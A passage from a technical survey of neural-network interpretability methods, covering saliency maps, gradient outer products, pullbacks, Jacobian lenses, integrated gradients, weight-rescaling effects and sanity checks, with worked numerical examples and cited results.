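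Pooling layers were a major cause of these failures. They shrink an image by summarising each small block of pixels, for example by its average. Stripes that alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next average to zero over a block of two, so pooling erases them. Other patterns may survive but be weakened, and training then takes longer to pick them out of the noise. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, performance became about equal across frequencies. Removing them technically gave the networks more capacity, so the earlier failures can't have come simply from having too many parameters.

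The researchers used the Fourier patterns only for convenience. When they used each architecture's own NADs instead, accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last, which is good evidence that the ordering is meaningful. Random patterns would have hidden these differences, because each one mixes favoured and unfavoured directions, and the networks did about equally well on all of them.

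Two experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first, the researchers added a weak signal to every training image that revealed its label, then tested a ResNet-18 on unaltered photographs. When the signal lay along the first NADs, test accuracy was very low because the network had relied on the signal and learned little else. When it lay along the last ones, the network made almost no use of it and classified normally. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote each photograph in terms of the NADs and reversed the order of the coefficients. This is a rotation, so it destroys no information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images dropped substantially. A random rotation would be a useful comparison, because it would also break up the local patterns that convolutions exploit.

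The AGOP averages over data with the trained weights fixed, so it can show what a particular network has learned. The NADs can't, because they average over untrained weights at a fixed input. But a leading eigenvector of the AGOP is weaker evidence of learning if it is also among the architecture's first NADs, just as a kernel feature is weaker evidence if it is already present at initialization. The network may still rely on that feature, as the ResNet-18 relied on the planted signal, but the architecture helps explain why the network uses it rather than others that would have worked as well.

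### Features that appear on few inputs

An average gives little weight to anything rare. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built their counterexample to the ansatz on this, with the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

All but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), where the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). On the remaining inputs, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 at random, and the term in x₃ and x₄ usually matters far more than the term in x₁ and x₂. Averaged over all inputs, the squared slope is about 0.0004 along x₁ and 0.000017 along x₃, so G is concentrated almost entirely on x₁ and x₂. But the x₃ and x₄ term has a coefficient 50 times as large, so fitting it requires most of the first layer's weight to be on x₃ and x₄. In a trained network with ten hidden units, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the convergence formula. Boix-Adsera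 and colleagues prove that suitable settings can make the similarity with the AGOP arbitrarily close to zero.

The remedy is to average over fewer inputs. Among the rare inputs alone, the average squared slope is about 1.7 along x₃ and 0.0007 along x₁, which reverses their order. This requires knowing which inputs to select, and a presence score can identify them for a known parameter direction.

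Averaging can exaggerate features as well as hide them, because G measures how steeply the output changes, not how far. Tansley and colleagues give the example of x₂ plus a fine ripple, (1/n)cos(n²x₁). With n = 10, the ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but its average squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for x₂. The top eigenvector of G therefore points along x₁, even though a network that ignored x₁ would be almost as accurate.

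To study one parameter direction v, it makes more sense to average the outer products of its input maps than those of the whole output's gradients, which means replacing f with the tangent response φ_v in the formula for G. For the squared unit with weights (1, 0), the output's gradient is (6, 0) at both (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the ordinary AGOP has 36 for x₁ and zero for x₂. The input maps along v = (0, 1) are (2, 6) and (−2, 6). Their averaged outer product has 4 for x₁, 36 for x₂ and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector points along x₂, the coordinate to which v adds weight.

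## Does changing the backward pass give more faithful maps?

Nearly all the maps so far come from ordinary backpropagation, and many are hard to read. One remedy is to average over inputs. Another is to change the rules that carry a direction back from the output to the input, without changing the network's predictions. This can produce much clearer maps, but they are useful only if they still describe the network.

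Researchers would like a map as simple as a linear model's weight vector. A model that computes f(x) = w·x has one weight per pixel, so one can display w as an image. Among all images of the same length, the one that is a positive multiple of w gets the highest score, so w shows the pattern the model responds to most strongly. The vector w is also the model's gradient at every input.

A deep network's gradient varies from input to input, sometimes abruptly. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, describe cases like this one:

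f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ReLU(x₃)

At (2, 3, 0.01), both units are on and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). At (2, 3, −0.01), the unit that depends only on x₃ is off and the gradient is (1, 1, 1). The inputs and outputs are almost identical, but x₃ is missing from one of the maps. An image classifier has a huge number of units that switch on and off like this, so its gradient can look like a jumble of partial patterns even if each unit responds to a clear one. Some noise may instead come from the network's reliance on non-robust features that themselves look random.

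### A different weight vector for each input

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network only multiplies and adds, so it computes

f(x) = A_x x + b_x

A_x is the input Jacobian, and b_x is the combined effect of the biases. Both depend on the input only through which units are on, so the network behaves like a large collection of linear models, and the input determines which one applies.

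Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, removed every bias from networks that remove noise from photographs. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every value inside it, including the output, without turning any ReLU on or off. The term b_x vanishes, so f(x) = A_x x exactly. Each row of A_x holds the weights that combine the noisy pixels into one cleaned pixel, and it can be displayed as an image.

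These images were easy to interpret. In smooth parts of a photograph, the network averaged over a wide area. Near an edge, it averaged along one side rather than across it. With more noise, the averages covered more pixels. Most of the singular values of A_x were close to zero, so the network was discarding all but a few of the 1,600 dimensions in a 40-by-40 patch. The output directions that it kept resembled features of the clean image. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, by Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023), adds that small eigenvalues of the Jacobian are informative even in a denoiser with biases, because they mark input changes that barely change the output.

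A raw Jacobian can therefore be clear even in a deep network. But denoisers are a favourable case, because each output pixel should resemble the input pixels around it. A classifier has to combine evidence from across the image into one score, and its training does not reward a clear gradient.

Most classifiers also have biases. Mohan and colleagues found that, in a denoiser with biases, b_x was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly at higher levels. A_x x may therefore not account for most of the output on unfamiliar inputs.

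### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz and colleagues extend this picture to networks with smooth nonlinear steps. They write each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, times the input, and combine the layers into a single matrix W(x). The pullback of an output direction u is

W(x)ᵀu

The pullback for the class "cat", for example, uses a vector u with a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere. In a ReLU network, the pullback is the gradient. The two differ when the matrix changes smoothly with the input, because the gradient includes the effect of that change and the pullback doesn't.

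The squared unit f(x) = (w·x)² shows how the pullback differs from the gradient. The pullback treats one factor w·x as a fixed gate that multiplies the other. At x = (3, 1), with weights w = (1, 0), the gate is 3, so the pullback is (3, 0), while the gradient is (6, 0). The pullback's dot product with the input is 9, which is the unit's output, while the gradient's is 18. But if x₁ rises from 3 to 3.01, the output rises by about 0.06, as the gradient predicts, whereas the pullback predicts only 0.03. The pullback therefore divides the current output correctly among the inputs but gets the effect of changing them wrong. In the same way, explaining what makes an image a car differs from explaining what would make it more of one.

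The split into gate and signal is also a choice. For f(x) = x₁x₂, the pullback is (x₂, 0) if x₂ is the gate and (0, x₁) if x₁ is the gate. Satkiewicz and colleagues follow natural conventions. In an attention head, they hold the attention weights fixed and pass the direction back only through the vectors that the head averages. In a normalization layer, which rescales its input using the input's mean and spread, they hold those statistics fixed.

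One can apply the idea to a parameter direction V by holding all the gates fixed and computing the input map as in a ReLU network. In networks with smooth gates, the resulting map omits the term through δ and any changes to gates in earlier layers. The map might therefore be a better guide to what V reads, but Satkiewicz and colleagues tested only class scores and list hidden neurons as future work.

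### Softening the switches

For a ReLU network, replacing gradients with pullbacks changes nothing, so Satkiewicz and colleagues also change the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, but they replace each ReLU's on-or-off slope with Φ(z/τ), where z is the value entering the ReLU, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and τ is a temperature they set to 0.6. A unit passes back nearly all of the signal it receives when z is far above zero, half when z is zero, and almost none when z is far below zero.

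In the earlier example, the softened map's entry for x₃ is about 0.49 at x₃ = 0.01 and 0.51 at x₃ = −0.01, while the ordinary gradient jumps from 0 to 1 between those points. A similar softening applies to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small block. If a block contains 1.0 and 0.9, ordinary backpropagation sends the whole signal to the 1.0. The softened version, at the temperature of 0.3 used for pooling, sends 58% to the 1.0 and 42% to the 0.9.

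Φ(z/τ) is the probability that a ReLU would be on after adding normal noise with standard deviation τ to z. For a single layer, the softened map is therefore the exact gradient of the noise-averaged output. Extending this to many layers assumes that nearby units vary independently, which is doubtful when they receive input from overlapping pixels. Even for a single layer, the softened map describes a blurred version of the network, because the true slope for x₃ is 0 or 1, never one half.

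### How the altered maps performed

A November 2026 revision of the paper compares pullbacks with gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG11 and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which uses attention. It tests single maps and averages of maps over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) or of both the image and the weights (FusionGrad). It also tests "ascent" maps, which record the total change to the image after five steps in the direction of the gradient or softened pullback.

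Five measures score the maps. Infidelity replaces patches of the image with random values and measures how badly the map predicts the change in the class score. Faithfulness Correlation grays out patches and checks whether those with larger entries matter more, while Monotonicity Correlation tests a similar relationship for groups of pixels. Focus uses mosaics of several photographs and measures how much of the map falls on the right class. Max Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly. These are some of the averages for ResNet-50:

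| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| Softened pullback | 5.99 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 1.267 |
| Pullback ascent | 5.38 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.244 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
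| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.244 | 0.788 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image. Neither it nor two other established baselines, GradientShap and DeepLift, had the best average on any measure for any network. Across all the networks, replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. Infidelity and Focus improved in every comparison.

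The ResNet-50 and VGG11 results test only the softening, because without it pullbacks and gradients are the same in those networks. PVT is the main test of pullbacks themselves, because Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't soften its attention. PVT's results improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in five, so the evidence for pullbacks is considerably weaker than the evidence for softening.

The measures are also somewhat biased towards softening. Infidelity uses large changes to the image, whereas a gradient describes tiny ones. On VGG11, five steps of ordinary gradient ascent cut Infidelity from 100 to 18.5, nearly matching the single softened pullback's 16.3. Much of the gain there seems to come from going beyond an infinitesimal step. Max Sensitivity improves with smoothness, which softening provides by design, and a map that never changed would get a perfect score. The best amount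 of softening can also depend on the measure. Lowering the pooling temperature improved Infidelity but worsened Focus and Max Sensitivity.

The most striking evidence is that photographs without ostriches acquired recognizable necks, eyes and beaks after ten steps towards "ostrich", while gradient ascent mostly added what looked like noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues did no smoothing and gave the method no information about what natural images look like, so the shapes must come from the network and the photograph. But a noisy map can also be faithful. If a network relies on non-robust features, a map that shows only beaks and necks leaves out part of what the network uses.

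### Does an altered map still describe the network?

Some earlier methods produced attractive maps that had little to do with the prediction. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that alter the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For all except DeepLIFT, the maps didn't depend on the parameters of the later layers, which are important for telling classes apart.

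This can happen when a rule passes back only positive contributions. Multiplying repeatedly by matrices with positive entries turns almost any starting vector towards the same direction. For example, multiplying three times by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 0) into (14, 13) and (0, 1) into (13, 14). The two perpendicular vectors become almost parallel, so maps for two different classes would look nearly the same.

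Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a simpler failure in guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU. In a network built on ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂), the signal reaching x₂ is always negative, so the map assigns x₂ zero on every input, even where x₂ affects the output. They also show that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Pullbacks can too, as the two answers for x₁x₂ show.

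Softened pullbacks keep negative weights and signals, so they needn't lose information about the later layers. Randomizing those layers would test this directly. Satkiewicz and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random other class. On ResNet-50, the correlation for softened pullbacks averaged only 0.06, but its standard deviation was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for gradients. Positive and negative correlations evidently cancelled in the average, and the two maps for an individual image were often strongly correlated, positively or negatively. The average was 0.21 for pullback ascent, compared with 0.002 for gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that different classes share visual features. This is plausible, but the results are also consistent with the maps depending less on the chosen class.

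Another limitation is that a pullback may not be the gradient of any function. For example, treating x₂ as the gate in x₁x₂ gives the pullback (x₂, 0). No function has this gradient, because the first entry changes with x₂ but the second doesn't change with x₁. Small enough steps along a function's gradient raise that function's value. Following a pullback may still raise the class score, but the mathematics of gradients doesn't guarantee it.

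### Exact linear maps for language models

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies the same idea to models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Their layers have no biases, but their gates, attention and normalization are smooth functions of the text. Golden lets the model run normally, then differentiates while holding the gates, attention weights and normalization statistics at the values they took. This gives one matrix J_i⁺ for each input token, and the final hidden vector is

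y = Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i

where x_i is the vector that represents token i. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters, about the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian didn't come close to reconstructing the output.

The tiny error shows that Golden did the calculation correctly, but isn't evidence that the matrices explain the model. If every step has the form A(x)x, holding each A(x) fixed must reproduce the output. The pullback of the squared unit also reconstructs its output perfectly, yet predicts only half the effect of raising x₁. An earlier version of Golden's paper warns that the matrices are very different even a short distance from the input. Golden's matrices are exact only at a single point, whereas a ReLU network keeps the same linear map until a unit turns on or off.

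Holding attention fixed also hides some tokens that matter. In the small network that finds a marker token and copies the token after it, the frozen map can show the copied token's contribution, because that token's vector passes through the attention head. It can't show how the markers directed the head's attention there, because it treats the attention weights as constants. For a parameter direction that changes which tokens a head attends to, the frozen map would leave out the main effect.

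The matrices do contain recognizable information. Golden gave Llama 3.2 3B the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The matrices' strongest input directions, converted into words, included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the output directions included the plausible next words "most" and "first". In the earlier version, Golden computed the matrices at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied them to unrelated text. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden gives three such examples and calls them pilot results. They show that the matrices can carry a concept into another text, but not how reliably.

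### Averaging the Jacobian between layers

A Jacobian computed on one text reflects both an activation's general effect and effects specific to that text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isolate the general effect with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they compute Jacobians that measure how the hidden vector at one position affects the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They average these over positions and 1,000 texts to get one matrix J per layer. Multiplying a hidden vector by J and converting the result to word scores shows which words the vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

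When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the model, its lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

The lens helps with only half of interpreting a parameter direction. Suppose V = urᵀ writes into a layer along u. Its tangent response contains the factor δ·u, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes along u. Apart from the final normalization, the lens gives the average of this factor for every word the model could produce. It can therefore suggest which words V tends to make the model produce, but it doesn't show which input words match r or whether V has its average effect in a particular text.

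The average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian for any individual text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the lens's response to a direction is the average size of the direction's effect multiplied by its consistency across later positions and its consistency across texts. A direction that changes an output by +2 in half of all texts and −2 in the other half has an average effect of zero, while one that always adds 0.5 remains in the average. The lens therefore loses effects that depend on context, which the average gradient outer product would keep.

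Ostrow and colleagues measured all three factors on held-out text in four open models. The lens's leading directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, and the factors declined steadily down the ranking. This is largely expected, because the lens selects for the product of the three factors. On Qwen3-14B, PCA directions had effects as large as the lens's after the fifth direction, so the lens's directions are distinguished more by their consistency than by the size of their effects.

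### Along the data and off it

A Jacobian describes the effect of every possible small change to an activation, including changes that no real text would cause. Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 on real text. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then give identical outputs on that text, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5). The gradients differ only in the second entry, which describes the effect of changing x₂, a change that never occurs on real text.

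In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) split each Jacobian into an on-data part and an off-data part. They estimate the directions in which the activations can vary around a given text and project the Jacobian onto those directions to get the on-data part. The remainder is the off-data part. In three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, lenses built from the on-data parts did substantially worse, and much of the useful information was in the off-data parts. The researchers had expected the on-data parts to carry most of it.

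The on-data parts weren't small in individual texts, but in middle and later layers they increasingly cancelled when averaged, because the directions available to the data differ between activations. When Mackey and colleagues instead projected the activation and used the ordinary lens, results for Qwen-2.5 7B improved on five of six sets of tests and stayed the same on the other. The failure therefore comes from the averaging, and it doesn't show that on-data directions are uninformative for a single input. Mackey and colleagues also show that changing the off-data part can change the lens's output while barely affecting the model's output.

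Training gives the Jacobian some connection to the data, because gradient steps add combinations of a layer's inputs to the rows of its weight matrix. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) relies on this fact, as does the simplest proof of the neural feature ansatz. The Jacobian from the layer's input to the output has the weight matrix as its last factor, so its rows are also combinations of those inputs, plus whatever remains of the random initial weights.

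In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian became concentrated along the activations' principal components, but it took substantially more components to account for the Jacobian than for the activations. Kang and colleagues note that the activations themselves changed during training, and that directions in which the data vary little can still have a large effect on the output. Cleaning up a map by keeping only the first few principal components could therefore erase something the network uses.

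Kang and colleagues regard the response to off-data directions as mostly left over from the random initial weights, which seems to conflict with what Mackey and colleagues found in language models. This may be partly because the two papers define "off the data" differently. Suppose the activations lie on a circle. Mackey and colleagues would count the direction towards the centre as off the data, because at any point the data varies only along the circle, but Kang and colleagues would count it as on the data, because the two principal components span the circle's whole plane. Projecting a map onto the data's directions could therefore keep a feature under one definition and remove it under the other.

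## When do the maps mislead, and how can that be tested?

A map can be an exact derivative of the network and still mislead readers who treat it as a picture of where a feature is. Sometimes the derivative approximates the network well only for input changes too small to answer the question. The map can also depend on choices unrelated to what the network computes, such as how its weights are scaled. Researchers have devised tests for many of these errors on ordinary saliency maps, and most of these tests can be adapted to parameter directions.

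### When the derivative is zero but the weight matters

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates saturation with a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A network's output can rise from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map shows nothing, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The same thing happens with weights. If x is multiplied by a weight w, with w = 1 and x = 2, then the direction v that raises w has a tangent response of zero and an input map of zero. But removing the weight would lower the output from 1 to 0. A response near zero can therefore mean either that the feature is absent or that it is so strongly present that the output can't go any higher.

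Integrated gradients repair this by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference point. As w goes from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate of 2 until w reaches ½ and at a rate of 0 after that. The total is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly the effect of removing the weight. For any parameter component P,

f(x;θ) − f(x;θ − P) = ∫₀¹ ∇_θ f(x; θ − P + tP)·P dt

so the effect of removing P is its average tangent response along the way. Braun and colleagues suggested integrated gradients as one way to improve APD's scores, though later decomposition methods switched to ablation. For the total alone, it is simpler to run the network with and without P.

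One can also apply the method to the tangent response itself, using a path through input space. For the squared unit at (3, 1), with v = (0, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), this assigns 3 to each coordinate, which adds up to the response of 6, whereas multiplying the input map by the input gave a total of 12.

This accounting requires a continuous function, so it can fail in a ReLU network. The network's output is continuous, but the tangent response jumps when a unit switches on. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, raising x₁ from 3 to 6 increased the response from 2 to 3. The derivative with respect to x₁ is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients attribute none of the increase to x₁. Comparing the two responses directly avoids the problem.

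The answer also depends on the reference and the path. In the single-ReLU example, the input x = 2 gets no credit if the reference is x = 1.5, because the output is already flat there. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), a straight path from (0, 0) gives x₁ all the credit, while changing one coordinate at a time and averaging over both orders gives each half. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls the preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the path in advance.

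### Rescaling the weights

Consider a network with four weights:

f = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂

At the input (1, 0), the gradient with respect to (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂) is (w₁, a₁, 0, 0). At (0, 1) it is (0, 0, w₂, a₂). The eNTK for these two inputs is therefore diagonal, with entries a₁² + w₁² and a₂² + w₂². If all the weights are 1, both entries are 2. Changing a₁ to ⅓ and w₁ to 3 leaves the function unchanged but raises the first entry to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.11. The kernel now has a clear leading eigenvector, which corresponds to x₁. Someone who ranked features by eigenvalue would conclude that the network depends mostly on x₁, although it depends equally on x₁ and x₂.

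The weights of a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing its function, as the earlier filter example showed and as *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) illustrates with a single neuron. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used such changes to make a minimum of the loss arbitrarily sharper. Kim's rescaled language classifiers, described earlier, show that rescaling can also change the rankings of attention heads.

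Ordinary training limits the problems rescaling causes, because weight decay gradually balances the layers. In this example, it would push the weights toward a₁ = w₁ = 1, which gives the smallest sum of squares. Rescaling is more of a concern when comparing networks trained in different ways.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the tangent response if v changes along with them. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the product of a gradient and a direction stays the same if both transform correctly. With all weights at 1, the direction that raises a₁ and w₁ equally has a response of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 at the input (1, 0). After the rescaling, this direction becomes (⅓, 3), and its response is 3 × ⅓ + ⅓ × 3 = 2. The paper studies changes of coordinates, not symmetries like this one, but the arithmetic is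 the same.

A parameter component made from the weights themselves rescales with them, so its response doesn't change. Problems arise when a method compares the lengths or angles of parameter vectors, as the eNTK does. Decomposition methods can also have problems. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that APD may treat a computation as more complex when the network spreads it over several layers, because APD measures simplicity by the rank of each layer's matrix.

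There are several ways to remove the dependence on scale:

| Kernel for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | All weights 1 | a₁ = ⅓, w₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary eNTK | diag(2, 2) | diag(9.11, 2) |
| Gradients multiplied by weights | diag(2, 2) | diag(2, 2) |
| Gradients normalized by the Fisher matrix | diag(2, 2) | diag(2, 2) |
| Gradients with respect to a₁w₁ and a₂w₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |

*Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposes the version in the second row, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by its weight. This gives the kernel J diag(θ)² Jᵀ. Tripling a weight in the example divides its gradient by three, so the product doesn't change. The paper proves that the kernel stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

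The drawback is that any weight that is zero contributes nothing to the kernel. For the squared unit with weights (1, 0), the gradients at (3, 1) and (3, −1) are (18, 6) and (18, −6), but multiplying by the weights turns both into (18, 0). This removes the direction v = (0, 1), which separates these inputs in the eNTK. The proof also doesn't fully cover attention heads, where multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged.

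The third row measures a direction by how much it changes the predictions. Its kernel is JF⁻¹Jᵀ, where F is the Fisher matrix averaged over the examples. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that training with gradients multiplied by F⁻¹ follows the same path regardless of how the network is parameterized, at least for infinitely small steps. But this kernel can fail to rank directions at all. If a network has one output and is trained with squared error, and its N examples have linearly independent gradients, then computing F from those same examples always makes the kernel N times the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are equal.

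Strictly, F has no inverse in that case, so the calculation uses a pseudoinverse. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that F normally lacks an inverse in networks with more parameters than necessary. Researchers usually add a small constant to F's diagonal to make it invertible, but the result no longer measures only the effect on predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues also show that any positive-definite measure of length gives consistent answers if it is transformed together with the parameters, so consistency can't determine which measure is right.

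The last row treats each product of weights along a path through the network as one parameter. This works well here, but a deep network has far too many paths to list. A simpler precaution is to scale every v so that its average squared response on a fixed set of examples is 1, which at least makes responses along different directions comparable.

### Signs, rotations and unused directions

If v is a kernel's parameter direction, so is −v, and a program may return either. Reversing v also reverses the input map, so pixels that would raise the response now appear to lower it. Averaging maps from two runs could therefore cancel a feature that both runs found. A sign convention solves this, such as choosing the sign that gives a particular example a positive response. Methods that decompose the weights don't have this problem, because their components must add up to θ. Reversing both u and r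 in V = urᵀ leaves V unchanged.

Equal eigenvalues cause a deeper ambiguity. When all four weights in the example are 1, the kernel is diag(2, 2), and any two perpendicular vectors will serve as its eigenvectors. Here are two choices:

| Eigenvectors | Tangent responses | Input maps |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | √2x₁ and √2x₂ | (√2, 0) and (0, √2) |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |

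The first choice suggests two features that use one pixel each, and the second suggests two features that each use both pixels, but neither is more correct. Both choices give the same sum of squared responses, 2x₁² + 2x₂², and the same sum of the maps' outer products. When eigenvalues are tied, it makes sense to report these sums instead of the individual maps.

Nearly equal eigenvalues are almost as bad. An off-diagonal entry of 0.05 turns a kernel's leading eigenvector by about 3 degrees if the diagonal entries are 3 and 2, but by 22.5 degrees if they are 2.1 and 2. The choice of examples could easily cause such small differences, so recomputing the kernel on a second sample is a good way to check whether an individual direction is stable.

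A direction's responses on every example may not determine its input map. For instance, x₂ might be zero in every example, like a corner pixel that is always black in a set of digit images. For the squared unit at (3, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have a response of 18, and their responses also match on every other example. But their input maps are (12, 0) and (12, 6), so the second map highlights an input that never varies in the data.

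*Flat oceans* (2026) studies parameter directions that have no first-order effect on a network's outputs for 10,000 digit images. In three small ReLU networks, rescaling symmetries and a second constructed set of directions together explained 98.8% to 99.8% of the space of such directions. Adding any of these directions to v leaves its responses on those images unchanged but may change its map. The eNTK's directions avoid arbitrary additions because each is a combination of the examples' gradients, but choosing directions this way again depends on how one measures the length of a parameter direction.

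### Small changes and shifts of the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested saliency maps on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels, which left the images looking the same. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the maps were made with gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Deliberately chosen changes had larger effects, and in one photograph they moved the brightest part of the map from a truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted label.

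The random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape and mostly show that the ranking of individual pixels is unreliable. Ghorbani and colleagues also give a good defence of the maps. A gradient describes the network at one exact input, and it is correct both before and after the change. The maps differ because the network's slope differs between two nearly identical images.

The problem also affects parameter gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions by multiplying a mixed derivative by a fixed parameter vector, which gives an input map of the loss, and changing each pixel according to the sign of its map entry. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Presence scores have the same weakness. If an image has 3,072 pixel values and the map's entries average 0.01 in size, changing every value by 0.03 in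 the direction of its entry's sign moves the response by about 0.9.

Levin and colleagues tried a milder version of this test on the shark photograph by averaging the filters' scores over noisy copies of it. The map changed little with up to 10% noise. As the noise increased, the sky faded and the seal became more prominent. At 50% noise, the network gave other labels such as "mongoose", and the map no longer matched the original. The map's stability under small random changes is reassuring, but the test covered only one photograph and no deliberate attack.

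Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, shifted all the inputs by a constant and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the network gave the same outputs as before. Ordinary input gradients pass this test because they don't change. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input do change, and integrated gradients can change too, depending on the reference point.

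Parameter directions are more vulnerable to a constant shift in the inputs, because the gradient for a first-layer weight includes the input as a factor. Suppose the squared unit has a bias of zero and 10 is added to x₂ in every input. The unit's output doesn't depend on x₂, so the bias doesn't need to change and the output for the input that was (3, 1) is still 9. But the response along v = (0, 1) goes from 6 to 66, and the input map goes from (2, 6) to (22, 6). The map changes only in the term through δ, while the term through a is still (0, 6). In a ReLU network the term through δ is zero, so the map would pass the test even though the presence score fails. Letting v also lower the bias by 10 restores the original results, but a presence score can depend on something as arbitrary as whether black is 0 or −1.

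### Randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training examples. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random.

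The results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In the map for one photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomized many of the network's layers. But the map's signs were scrambled, and its rank correlation with the original map was near zero when they kept the signs. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiply by the input, which already contains the bird. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced convincing maps.

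A map's appearance also depends on how researchers display it. Levin and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of gradients by size and blurred the result slightly. They published the results of their randomization test only as pictures, without a numerical measure. They considered the shuffled-label test inapplicable because they use their method to investigate one particular trained model. Researchers could still train a second network on shuffled labels and check whether its salient filters produce similar maps.

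*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges these tests by showing that their results depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as ordinary gradients did. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable and found that randomizing the weights greatly changed the maps. The paper takes this as evidence that the maps show what the model sees, but a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

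Randomization requires more care with parameter directions. Suppose V = urᵀ changes the first layer of a ReLU network. Its input map is then

(δ·u) r

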